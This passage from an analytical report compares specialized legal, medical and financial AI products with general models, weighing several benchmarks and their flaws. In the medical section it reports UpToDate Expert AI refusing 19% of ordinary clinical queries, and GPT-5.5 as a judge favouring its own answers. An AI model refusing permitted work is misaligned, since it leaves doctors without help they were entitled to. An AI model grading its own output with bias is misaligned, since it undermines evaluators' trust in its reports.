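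For the August results, attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. CoCounsel took less than eight minutes per task, and the company estimates that a lawyer would have needed six hours on average. Alexander reports that the attorneys judged CoCounsel's response stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

That is an impressive result if the attorneys judged fairly. But on more than 60% of the tasks, they did not find CoCounsel's response stronger. The post does not say how many of those responses were as good as the reference, how many contained serious errors, or whether the attorneys knew which response came from the company's product. The eight minutes do not include the time a lawyer would need to check the work. Alexander's earlier post says that systems tuned for general benchmarks often struggle with real legal workflows, but neither post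 gives another system's score.

Thomson Reuters itself also ran the July comparison of its Thomson model with general models. Legaltech News' *Thomson Reuters Provides Benchmarking Data for Forthcoming LLM* (2026) reported that the comparison concerned a single model, which the company planned to add to one feature of CoCounsel Legal.

Harvey has published tests of general models on its Legal Agent Benchmark, which contains more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 grading criteria. A model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of tasks, GPT-5.5 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%, according to Blockchain.News' *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results*.

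Much of the reason these scores are so low is that a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, and each task has about 62. If a model met each criterion 96% of the time and its misses were independent, it would pass only about 8% of tasks. Real misses probably cluster in the harder tasks, so this is only an illustration, but a model can do most of a job correctly and still score close to zero. A buyer would need to see Harvey's own product scored the same way to learn whether specialization helps.

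Harvey's other new test would be a poor basis for such a comparison even if it included Harvey's product. *Harvey AI Launches BigLaw Bench Research to Test Legal AI Limits* (Anderson, 2026) describes a set of case-law problems that leading general models with web search cannot yet solve reliably. Harvey and its partner Snorkel AI built the test to find those models' weaknesses, and it is a sensible way to do so. But any system that makes different mistakes would look better than the general models on questions chosen because those models fail them, even if it were no more accurate overall.

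Lou and Shin argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) that legal benchmarks use questions in which legal experts have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. People without lawyers often bury the important facts, leave some out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. In a small experiment, Lou and Shin altered multiple-choice questions from LEXam to resemble such input, and three models performed worse.

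This study did not test any commercial legal product, so its result favors neither specialized products nor general models. But it limits what the other studies can show, because lawyers and researchers wrote or selected the questions in both the Stanford and Vals AI tests. A legal aid group that wants a tool for its clients should not expect the same accuracy, and the best tool for a lawyer may not be the best one for a tenant facing eviction.

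### What court cases can show

According to Vals AI, by October 2025 there were more than 370 reported instances worldwide of legal practitioners filing AI-assisted court documents with invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Many of the best-known instances involve general chatbots. In 2023, for example, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Specialized tools have also been involved in such filings.

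In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan used the firm's in-house AI platform to add case law to a motion. Eight of the nine cases in the motion did not exist. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The law firms had to pay about $31,000.

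*Lacey* shows how hard it is to trace an error to a particular product. The lawyer used two legal tools and a general one, Gemini, and the invented cases could have come from Gemini alone. Even with only one tool, the court usually learns about its use from the lawyer, who may not remember exactly what happened and has reasons to blame the software.

A count of court cases can prove that a kind of error happens, but it can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings each tool contributed to. Suppose that courts had identified 300 incidents from 3 million filings prepared with general models, and 10 from 50,000 filings prepared with legal products. The legal products would have far fewer incidents but twice the rate, at 1 in 5,000 filings compared with 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the real rate could be lower for legal products.

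Researchers have begun to estimate how common AI use is in court. According to Stanford HAI, Daniel Ho, a researcher on the Stanford study, found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. These signs do not show which AI product wrote a document.

The incidents that come to light are also a biased sample of the errors, because invented cases are easier to catch than real cases that do not support the claim. If legal products invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, as the Stanford examples suggest, court records will miss a larger share of their errors than of a general chatbot's errors. Lawyers who check their citations also remove errors before filing, so the records partly reflect how careful each tool's users are.

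## What independent tests show in medicine

Three large studies compared clinical AI products with frontier general models in 2026. Clinical products did better in two, and general models did better in the third. Taken together, the results modestly favor the best clinical products, as of mid-2026, on questions doctors ask about managing patients. They do not show that building a product for medicine is enough to make it reliable. UpToDate Expert AI, for example, scored below all three general models in the NYU study, the only one of the three studies to include it in the main comparison.

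The studies measure different things. NOHARM, by Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, counts recommendations that could harm a patient. The NYU study scores answers to exam questions, test conversations and doctors' own queries. The point-of-care study by Feng and colleagues records which of two answers a physician prefers.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They narrowed 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024 to 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten small changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants make up the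 1,100 tasks in the July 2026 version.

To grade the advice, the researchers compiled a list of good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight general models suggested 17,278 actions, which the researchers merged into 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. For a simple urinary tract infection, the right actions include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and the wrong ones include opioids for the pain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it that way.

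One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying nivolumab again, at a slower rate and with other drugs to reduce the reaction. The researchers present Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

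The main comparison covered 20 recent language models and four clinical products that search medical sources: AMBOSS LiSA, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and OpenEvidence. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical products had the lowest rates. The differences among the four were not statistically significant, although AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) and Doximity both claim first place. Some articles, such as ICT Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026), give a maximum of 22.2%, which matches the study's first version.

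Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so the researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, and every real system did better. Tests can treat refusals very differently. When a legal product declined a question, Magesh and colleagues labeled the reply incomplete, which did not raise the product's hallucination rate. In NOHARM, a refusal counts as omitting every action the patient needed, so a product can't improve its score by declining hard questions.

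### The severity-weighted score

A count of severe errors ignores moderate ones and gives no credit for useful advice. The study's main measure is therefore a weighted F1 score, which combines two fractions:

precision = points for appropriate actions recommended ÷ points for all listed actions recommended

recall = points for appropriate actions recommended ÷ points for all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

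Bad advice lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. An action is worth 1, 8 or 24 points, depending on whether getting it wrong would cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Actions of uncertain value get one-third weight, and partly covered actions get half credit.

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Leaving out one could cause severe harm, leaving out either of two others could cause moderate harm, and the remaining four matter only mildly. Weighted by these harms, all seven together are worth 44 points. System A recommends the most important action, one of the moderate ones, and one mildly inappropriate action. System B recommends the other six appropriate actions but not the most important one, and nothing inappropriate.

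| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions recommended | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Weighted precision | 32/33 = 97% | 20/20 = 100% |
| Weighted recall | 32/44 = 73% | 20/44 = 45% |
| Weighted F1 | 83% | 62.5% |
| F1 if every action counted equally | 40% | 92% |

System B scores far higher if every action counts equally, but System A has the higher weighted score because it included what the patient most needed. The choice of weights can therefore change which system ranks higher. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because nearby values gave almost the same ranking of models. They did not estimate that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm, so the score is better for ranking systems than for judging how safe any one of them is.

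On this measure, the clinical products as a group beat four leading general models: the best model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best one with downloadable weights. The clinical group led with and without the prompt for complete recommendations, which helped only the general models. Its scores also fell less when irrelevant details of a case changed, which is evidence of better consistency.

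### How much weight NOHARM can bear

NOHARM is the strongest evidence so far that clinical products can be more reliable than general models, because it measures potential harm and no vendor ran it. But the clinical products' lead may come partly from search. These products look up medical sources before they answer, and the paper's methods do not mention web search for the general models. If the general models answered from memory, the comparison has the same weakness as the Stanford study of legal tools. A hospital choosing between OpenEvidence and a general model that can search would then learn much less from NOHARM.

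The general group included the best model with downloadable weights, which may have lowered the group's average. The group result therefore does not show that every clinical product beat the best general model.

Two versions of Gemini, a general model, did the grading. One picked out the actions in each answer and matched them to the list, and the other reviewed the matches. Wu and colleagues compared the results with 1,410 labels from three physicians. The grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.804, where 1 is perfect, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.784. A general model might favor answers from other general models, but the clinical products scored higher, so that bias can't explain their lead.

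The grader's strictness is a bigger concern. It often marked an action as missing when an answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might consider too obvious to write down. This probably raises every system's error rate, but it hurts brief answers most. A vendor that uses hidden instructions to make its model give a full management plan would gain an advantage that has little to do with medical knowledge. However, when the researchers tested a penalty for long answers, the ranking hardly changed.

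The main test used APIs, but doctors normally use a clinical product through its website or app. The lower scores when websites were tested by hand may only reflect those tests' earlier dates (April and May 2026, compared with May and June). If the websites are worse, doctors get worse performance than the headline result suggests. Vendors also had to grant API access to enter the main comparison, so a vendor that expected a poor result could stay out, as in the Vals AI study of legal research.

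Contamination is less of a worry. The researchers published 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private, and systems that did well on one part also did well on the other. They also gave two models the published cases to memorize. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, a pattern that none of the tested systems showed. Daniel Nadler of OpenEvidence, who disputed Doximity's score, told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that a rigorous study would not let systems with perfect memories ask for re-tests. These results partly answer his objection. The paper mentions one re-test request, from a product in the hand-tested group that was being updated at the time, and reports both results.

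The clinical products' lead is also recent. In the study's first version, the clinical product AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 had no advantage over the best general model. It made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8, according to PPC Land. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1 and GPT-5 made 14.5. The researchers changed both the test and the list of systems after that version, so it is hard to tell how much the products themselves improved.

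### The NYU study

The study from NYU Langone Health reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. Dennstädt reports the scores on all three of its tests in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site Heise. The first test, MedQA, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second, HealthBench, scores open-ended answers against criteria written by physicians. The third used the 100 queries from NYU Langone's internal ChatGPT. Twelve blinded physicians rated the replies from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

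| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 tasks) | Doctors' queries (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

The MedQA result is weak evidence against the clinical products because Claude beat OpenEvidence by only 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but a panel of AI models graded that test. The test using doctors' queries is the most useful, and Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi both told Spichak they found it the most compelling. The general models led OpenEvidence by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on its four-point scale. Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above ordinary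 search results, did about as well as the two clinical products.

The physicians' ratings showed no statistically significant difference in safety. But in written comments, they often noted missing clinical content and safety-relevant omissions in answers from OpenEvidence and Google. They also found some of OpenEvidence's answers hard to follow.

UpToDate Expert AI may instead have scored low because it refused 19% of the queries, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. If each refusal received the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's overall score. If refusals received full marks for safety and the lowest marks for everything else, its other answers averaged about 3.5, close to Claude's overall score. Refusals could therefore explain most or all of the gap. But if the average excludes refusals, UpToDate's answers were worse than the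 general models'. Either way, a doctor would have received no help with about one query in five.

According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the researchers concluded that the clinical tools were probably safe for routine use but no better than frontier models. They also suggested that hospitals develop their own models using institutional data.

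### The vendors' objections

eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that OpenAI created HealthBench and also made the model that scored highest on it. One of the journal's reviewers had described an "unavoidable epistemic circularity", meaning that the tests, the scoring standards and the general models all had related origins.

OpenEvidence also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style. Kucharski quotes its example of an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. That would be a poor reason to mark down medical advice, but one example can't show how much style contributed to the 14-to-25-point gap between OpenEvidence and the general models.

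The company's most serious accusation was that the NYU researchers had a conflict of interest. It claimed that they had asked for API access to power a competing in-house product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann told Spichak that his team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and his institution required. Even if OpenEvidence's account is right, the physicians rating the answers did not know which system had produced each one, so a grudge could not easily have affected their ratings. It could have affected the choice of queries, and the team has published only a sample of those.

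Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, objected that the study had a small sample, could not be reproduced, and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The last objection is reasonable, because twelve physicians can agree that an answer reads well and still miss an error outside their specialties. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to the study that OpenEvidence prefers.

### Which answer physicians prefer

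Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The doctors asked, for example, what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, and how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar control in a patient with prediabetes. A language model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then answered the reworded questions through their APIs, with web search switched on for the general models.

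Each physician saw two unlabeled answers to a question from their own specialty and, on each of five dimensions, chose the better one or called them about equal. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main result is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons between the two and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three when physicians saw only the text of the answers.

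| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The table covers only preferences, so it doesn't show how often any system gave wrong or dangerous advice. Suppose two products answer 100 questions. The first product's answers are slightly more precise on 50, equal on 45, and dangerously wrong on 5, while the second is never dangerously wrong. The first product has a win difference of +45 for accuracy, even though it made all the dangerous errors. A hospital that cares mostly about avoiding rare disasters could choose the wrong product based on this result.

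Many of the preferences were also mild, and physicians seldom saw a large difference in accuracy. OpenEvidence still led when the researchers counted only answers rated "much better", but its win difference for accuracy fell to +9.6. Claude's became +2.8 and Gemini's +0.2.

Answer length helps explain GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead, because it had a win difference of +17.2 even when its answer was shorter.

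The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to notice a familiar mistake but not to look up many facts or open many sources. Two physicians who rated the same pair agreed only moderately after accounting for chance, and they barely agreed on ease of checking.

The ratings for source quality need particular care. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the table came from physicians who could not see the citations, so they must have judged the sources from what the text mentioned. Its lead grew when other physicians saw the citations too. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from the product and confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not test whether the sources supported the claims. Misgrounded answers like those Magesh and colleagues found in legal products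 could therefore have gone undetected in both studies.

### OpenEvidence's part in the survey

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey, helped plan the data collection and paid the physicians. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions make it unlikely that anyone adjusted the numbers afterward, but they can't remove a bias in who responded to the survey.

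The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 finished, a completion rate of 1.2%. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Among account holders, the product's win difference for accuracy was +33.8, compared with +22.6 among the others. Familiarity may have helped the product, but it also led among physicians without accounts. These physicians could still have been unusually interested in the company, since it sent the invitation.

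Other vendors' surveys have also favored their own products. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports 1,315 comparisons from late 2025 in which physicians favored the company's DoxGPT more than twice as often as its rivals, which included OpenEvidence and ChatGPT. In 67% of the evaluations, the physician rated the preferred answer as nearly the same or only slightly better. Doximity attributes the similarity to the products' use of comparable base models.

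### Language models as judges

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but they ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness.

Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement used here, is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the five dimensions, Gemini's agreement with the physicians was 0.47, Claude's was 0.27 and GPT-5.5's was −0.20. Combining the three judges did not help, as their combined ranking averaged −0.07. The models judged with minimal reasoning and simple instructions, so a better-designed judge might do well. NOHARM's grader matched physicians closely, but it checked answers against a detailed list of actions for each case, which is easier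 than deciding which of two answers is better.

In the NYU study, AI models graded HealthBench, so a judge's preference for its own answers could have raised GPT-5.2's score. That preference is less likely to explain why OpenEvidence scored near the bottom, since similar judges usually ranked it first in the point-of-care study. The NYU physicians also preferred the general models on the doctors' queries.

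### Why the studies may disagree

The three studies differed in almost every part of their design.

| | NOHARM | NYU study | Point-of-care study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical products | AMBOSS LiSA, Doximity Ask, Glass Health, OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Source of questions | Stanford doctors' requests to specialists | MedQA, HealthBench and queries to NYU's internal ChatGPT | Queries to OpenEvidence, with HealthBench as a check |
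| Graders | Language models, using ratings by physicians | Answer key, AI panel and 12 physicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty |
| Prompting | None, or a request for complete advice | Doctors' queries, anonymized | Doctors' queries, reworded, with little added prompting |
| Access | APIs in the main test | Websites for clinical products, APIs for general models | APIs for all, with web search for general models |
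| Measure | Severe errors and weighted F1 | Accuracy, points and ratings from 1 to 4 | Share of comparisons won minus share lost |
| Vendor's role | Gave API access | None known | Supplied questions, ran the survey and paid graders |
| Ahead | Clinical products | General models | Clinical product |

The source of the questions can't explain the whole disagreement, because two of the studies used HealthBench and got opposite results. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence trailed the general models by at least 14 points on HealthBench. In the point-of-care study, physicians who compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions gave OpenEvidence a win difference of +14.1 for accuracy, and it also led on the other four dimensions.

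The two teams may have drawn different questions from HealthBench, but a reversal this large probably has other causes, such as the grading method. The NYU team's AI panel checked each answer against fixed criteria, while the physicians in the other study compared two answers and applied their own standards. A specialist may prefer an answer that omits several checklist items if they consider those items unimportant.

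Differences in access and timing could also explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The NYU team submitted its first draft in December 2025 and used OpenEvidence's website. Feng and colleagues used the API version from June 15, 2026, partly because copying answers from the website can cut them off or spoil their formatting. NOHARM's hand tests also produced lower scores than its API tests. If OpenEvidence improved during the spring, or if its website gives weaker answers than its API, all three studies' results could be accurate for the versions they tested.

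The results on omissions fit this explanation. NYU's reviewers criticized OpenEvidence for leaving things out, yet the clinical products did best in NOHARM, where most errors were omissions. The difference could come from a change in the product's instructions or from the questions, since a short query gives fewer clues than a detailed consultation about what a complete answer should include.

Differences in prompting probably explain more of the studies' conflicting results than differences in model version. Both studies that clinical products won favor a system that gives a full, well-sourced answer without being asked for one. A hospital could remove part of that advantage by writing its own instructions for a general model. In NOHARM, such instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Newer general models are unlikely to explain the results, because the point-of-care study used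 later versions of GPT and Claude than the NYU study did, which should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to win.

All of these results are out of date for anyone buying now. Bruce reports that OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians in September 2026, after all three studies had collected their answers.

### What Microsoft added to a general model

In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of its own diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The test is not independent evidence, but unlike the other three studies, it compares the system with its underlying models used alone.

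MAI-DxO, which has no medical model of its own, has one general model play five doctors, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the work.

In one simulated case, a patient had months of falls, weak legs and bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO took into account that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers found that models used on their own sometimes stuck to their first idea, the problem the dissenting doctor is meant to solve.

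On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right about 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult references. On emergency department cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, so the comparison with generalists makes the system look better than it should.

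The comparison with bare models matters more to a buyer. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger base models and that Microsoft's system added to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This partly supports both sides of the debate, because a vendor can improve a general model without retraining it, but a product that keeps an old base model will probably perform worse than a newer model.

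The bare models in Microsoft's comparison received only a basic prompt. As with the medical fine-tuning studies, a better prompt might have produced part of the same gain. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had one model review another's advice. Teams of models from different companies scored an average of 2.6 points higher than a model that reviewed itself, but the final reviewer had to be strong, and some teams did worse than the best model alone. An extra layer of checking can therefore help or hurt, so a buyer should ask for results with and without it.

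Diagnosis is also a small part of what doctors ask these tools about. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about a study in *JAMA*, reports that 33.1% of 271 million questions to OpenEvidence were about treatment and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Three of that study's authors work for OpenEvidence, but the figures suggest that a hospital should give more weight to NOHARM and the tests on doctors' own queries than to diagnostic puzzles or licensing exams.

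### When doctors use the tools

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including clinical AI products.

The physicians scored higher when they had access to GPT-5.4 or to AI tools of their choice, but they still scored below the best general models working alone. Some barely used the AI, and those who exchanged messages with GPT-5.4 sent an average of only 1.8 per case. They often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice, because the physicians and the model missed different things.

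The trial does not show whether a clinical product would have helped more than GPT-5.4. Physicians chose their own tools in the unrestricted condition, so those who chose a particular product may already have been more skilled or careful. OpenEvidence (2026) advertises that these physicians chose its product more often than all other chatbots combined, but its popularity does not show that it improved their plans. To compare the two kinds of tool, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to use one or the other.

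Doctors may also find it hard to notice what an answer leaves out. In the *JAMA* study, between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. A cardiologist who asks about a skin condition can check the answer against its sources, but may not know which recommendation is missing.

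## What is known about finance

Much less is known about finance than about law or medicine. A specialized product finished first in three small independent comparisons from 2026, but the lead was narrow in the most detailed one, and two general tools scored higher than the winner on the accuracy of historical figures. Most finance benchmarks test only general models, so they show how hard the work is but not whether a specialized product does it better.

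### How correct figures produce a wrong answer

Many financial answers are calculated numbers that don't appear in any source. A citation check can therefore confirm every input and still miss a calculation error.

One question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test of general models, is whether the US health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate for 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. Centene's medical costs in 2020 were $86.264 billion, and its accounts contain two revenue figures that could serve as the denominator for this percentage.

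| Revenue figure used | Amount | Medical costs as a share | Against the 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium revenues | $100,055 million | 86.22% | Above, so no rebate |
| Premium and service revenues | $103,800 million | 83.11% | Below, so a rebate seems due |

The first ratio is right, because Centene's definition excludes service revenues. A model that used the second figure would cite two real numbers from the right company, year and filing, divide them correctly, and reach the opposite conclusion. Even the right ratio is a simplification, because the minimum applies to individual plans. At the end of 2020, Centene had a liability of $238 million for plans that had fallen short under one federal law.

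Restated accounts cause similar trouble. Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million, then sells a division and restates that year's revenue as $450 million to exclude it. If revenue the next year is $480 million, the business has grown by 6.7%. A model that took last year's figure from the original filing would report a 4% decline.

A figure can also come from the wrong part of a company. For one quarter, Hero MotoCorp, an Indian motorcycle maker, reported revenue of 9,827.05 crore rupees for the whole group and 9,775.77 crore for the standalone company, without its subsidiaries. Units can also cause errors. A crore is ten million, so a reader who took the figure to be in millions would understate it by a factor of ten.

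The fiscal year a question refers to can be ambiguous. Daloopa, which sells financial data, asked several chatbots for the overseas building backlog of the Japanese company Hazama Ando at the end of fiscal 2022. ChatGPT and Grok answered ¥14,569 million. Daloopa marked both answers wrong because its answer key listed ¥10,969 million, and concluded that the chatbots had used fiscal 2023 data. But Grok had attributed its figure to the year ended March 2023, which it labeled fiscal 2022. Many Japanese companies name a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so Grok may have been right.

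These errors have more chances to occur when a model compares periods or companies. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for 17 models on a test called Fin-RATE. Compared with questions about a single document, their accuracy fell by 18.6% when they had to follow a company over time and by 14.35% when they had to compare companies.

ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, warns that AI tools often insert a fixed number in a spreadsheet where a formula should be. The number may be right at first, so the error can go unnoticed until an analyst changes the assumptions behind it and the number doesn't update.

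### Independent tests of products

Wall Street Prep, a company that trains bankers, asked four AI tools to build a three-statement model of Apple, an assignment it also gives its trainees. A three-statement model is a spreadsheet that links the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. The tools were Shortcut v7.4 (an Excel add-in made for financial work), Claude Opus 4.6 in Excel, Microsoft Copilot with GPT-5, and ChatGPT 5.2. *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)* (Feldman, 2026) gives eight scores for each tool, along with the scores that human analysts typically get. Christie (2026) announced the result on Shortcut's behalf in February 2026, in *#1 Excel AI Agent*.

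| Score out of 10 | Shortcut | Claude | Copilot | ChatGPT | Weak human analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight scores | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Historical data, assumptions and sourcing | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Average without speed, formatting and commenting | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Shortcut won overall partly because it was fast and its spreadsheet looked professional. Copilot ranks first in the last row of the table, which includes only the five scores most relevant to whether the numbers are right. But Copilot also built the simplest model, which left it less room for mistakes.

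Shortcut and Claude both invented some of Apple's historical figures. The individual lines were slightly wrong but added up to the correct subtotals, so checking the totals would not have revealed the errors. Feldman thinks finding these errors would take an analyst longer than typing in the figures by hand. On a second attempt, which did not count, Shortcut made almost no such mistakes, while Claude still made many.

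This was one assignment about one company, so the 0.4-point gap between Shortcut and Claude could easily be chance. Wall Street Prep also sells advice on choosing AI tools. Shortcut runs on Claude and, according to Anthropic, sends several copies of the model to examine different sheets of a workbook at the same time. The test therefore mostly measured what Shortcut's software adds to Claude, which was little on this assignment.

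The consultancy Ankura ran a broader test of five tools: Claude for Excel, Copilot, ChatGPT in Excel, and the free and paid versions of Shortcut. Each built a long-range plan, a 13-week cash flow forecast and a customer profitability analysis for a fictional retailer. Ankura's *Putting AI to the Test* (2026) reports that all five finished in 7 to 10 minutes, but none produced a model that was ready to use. Every tool got basic formulas wrong or left the structure incomplete or inconsistent. Shortcut (2026) reports that its paid version ranked first, ahead of Claude. Ankura gave each tool a single prompt and no chance to correct its work, which is harsher than normal use.

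*AI in finance*, by the research firm Opimas, compared systems on analysts' everyday tasks, such as studying competitors and estimating market size. The specialized product Brightwave did best, Gemini came second and Perplexity came last, but every system hallucinated or gave inconsistent results. Opimas also saw specialized vendors' products make errors during demonstrations because they drew on outside data and websites and could not determine which of two conflicting figures was right.

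These tests leave out most of the products that banks and investors are likely to consider. Searches found no independent scores comparing AlphaSense, Hebbia or Rogo with general models.

### What vendors' own tests add

The most detailed comparison of a finance product with recent general models comes from Samaya, which sells AI research tools to investors. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 220 research questions, which range from finding how many people US Steel employs to screening large biotech companies in several steps. Finance experts wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for the answers, about 52 per question. Three language models judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the majority decided.

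Some general models had only web search. Others had an open-source set of finance tools that included web search, a calculator, and access to US company filings and market prices.

| System | Web search only | With open-source finance tools | With Samaya's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% | Not tested |
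| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 49.2% | Not tested |
| Samaya, high effort | Not tested | Not tested | 56.0% |

Samaya scored 23 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 with web search, but giving Claude the open-source tools closed about half of that gap. The tools helped GPT-5.5 even more and did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro. Samaya's lead over the best general model using those tools was under 7 points.

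That lead may overstate the product's advantage. Samaya's experts wrote more than 4,500 questions, and the company kept about 4,300 of them for internal development and future releases. Its engineers could therefore have tuned the product on thousands of similar questions. The score also measures completeness better than correctness, because an answer gains credit for each criterion it meets and loses none for an additional false statement. (A different benchmark has the same name: Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, set 25 modeling tasks that take a skilled person over 18 hours on average.)

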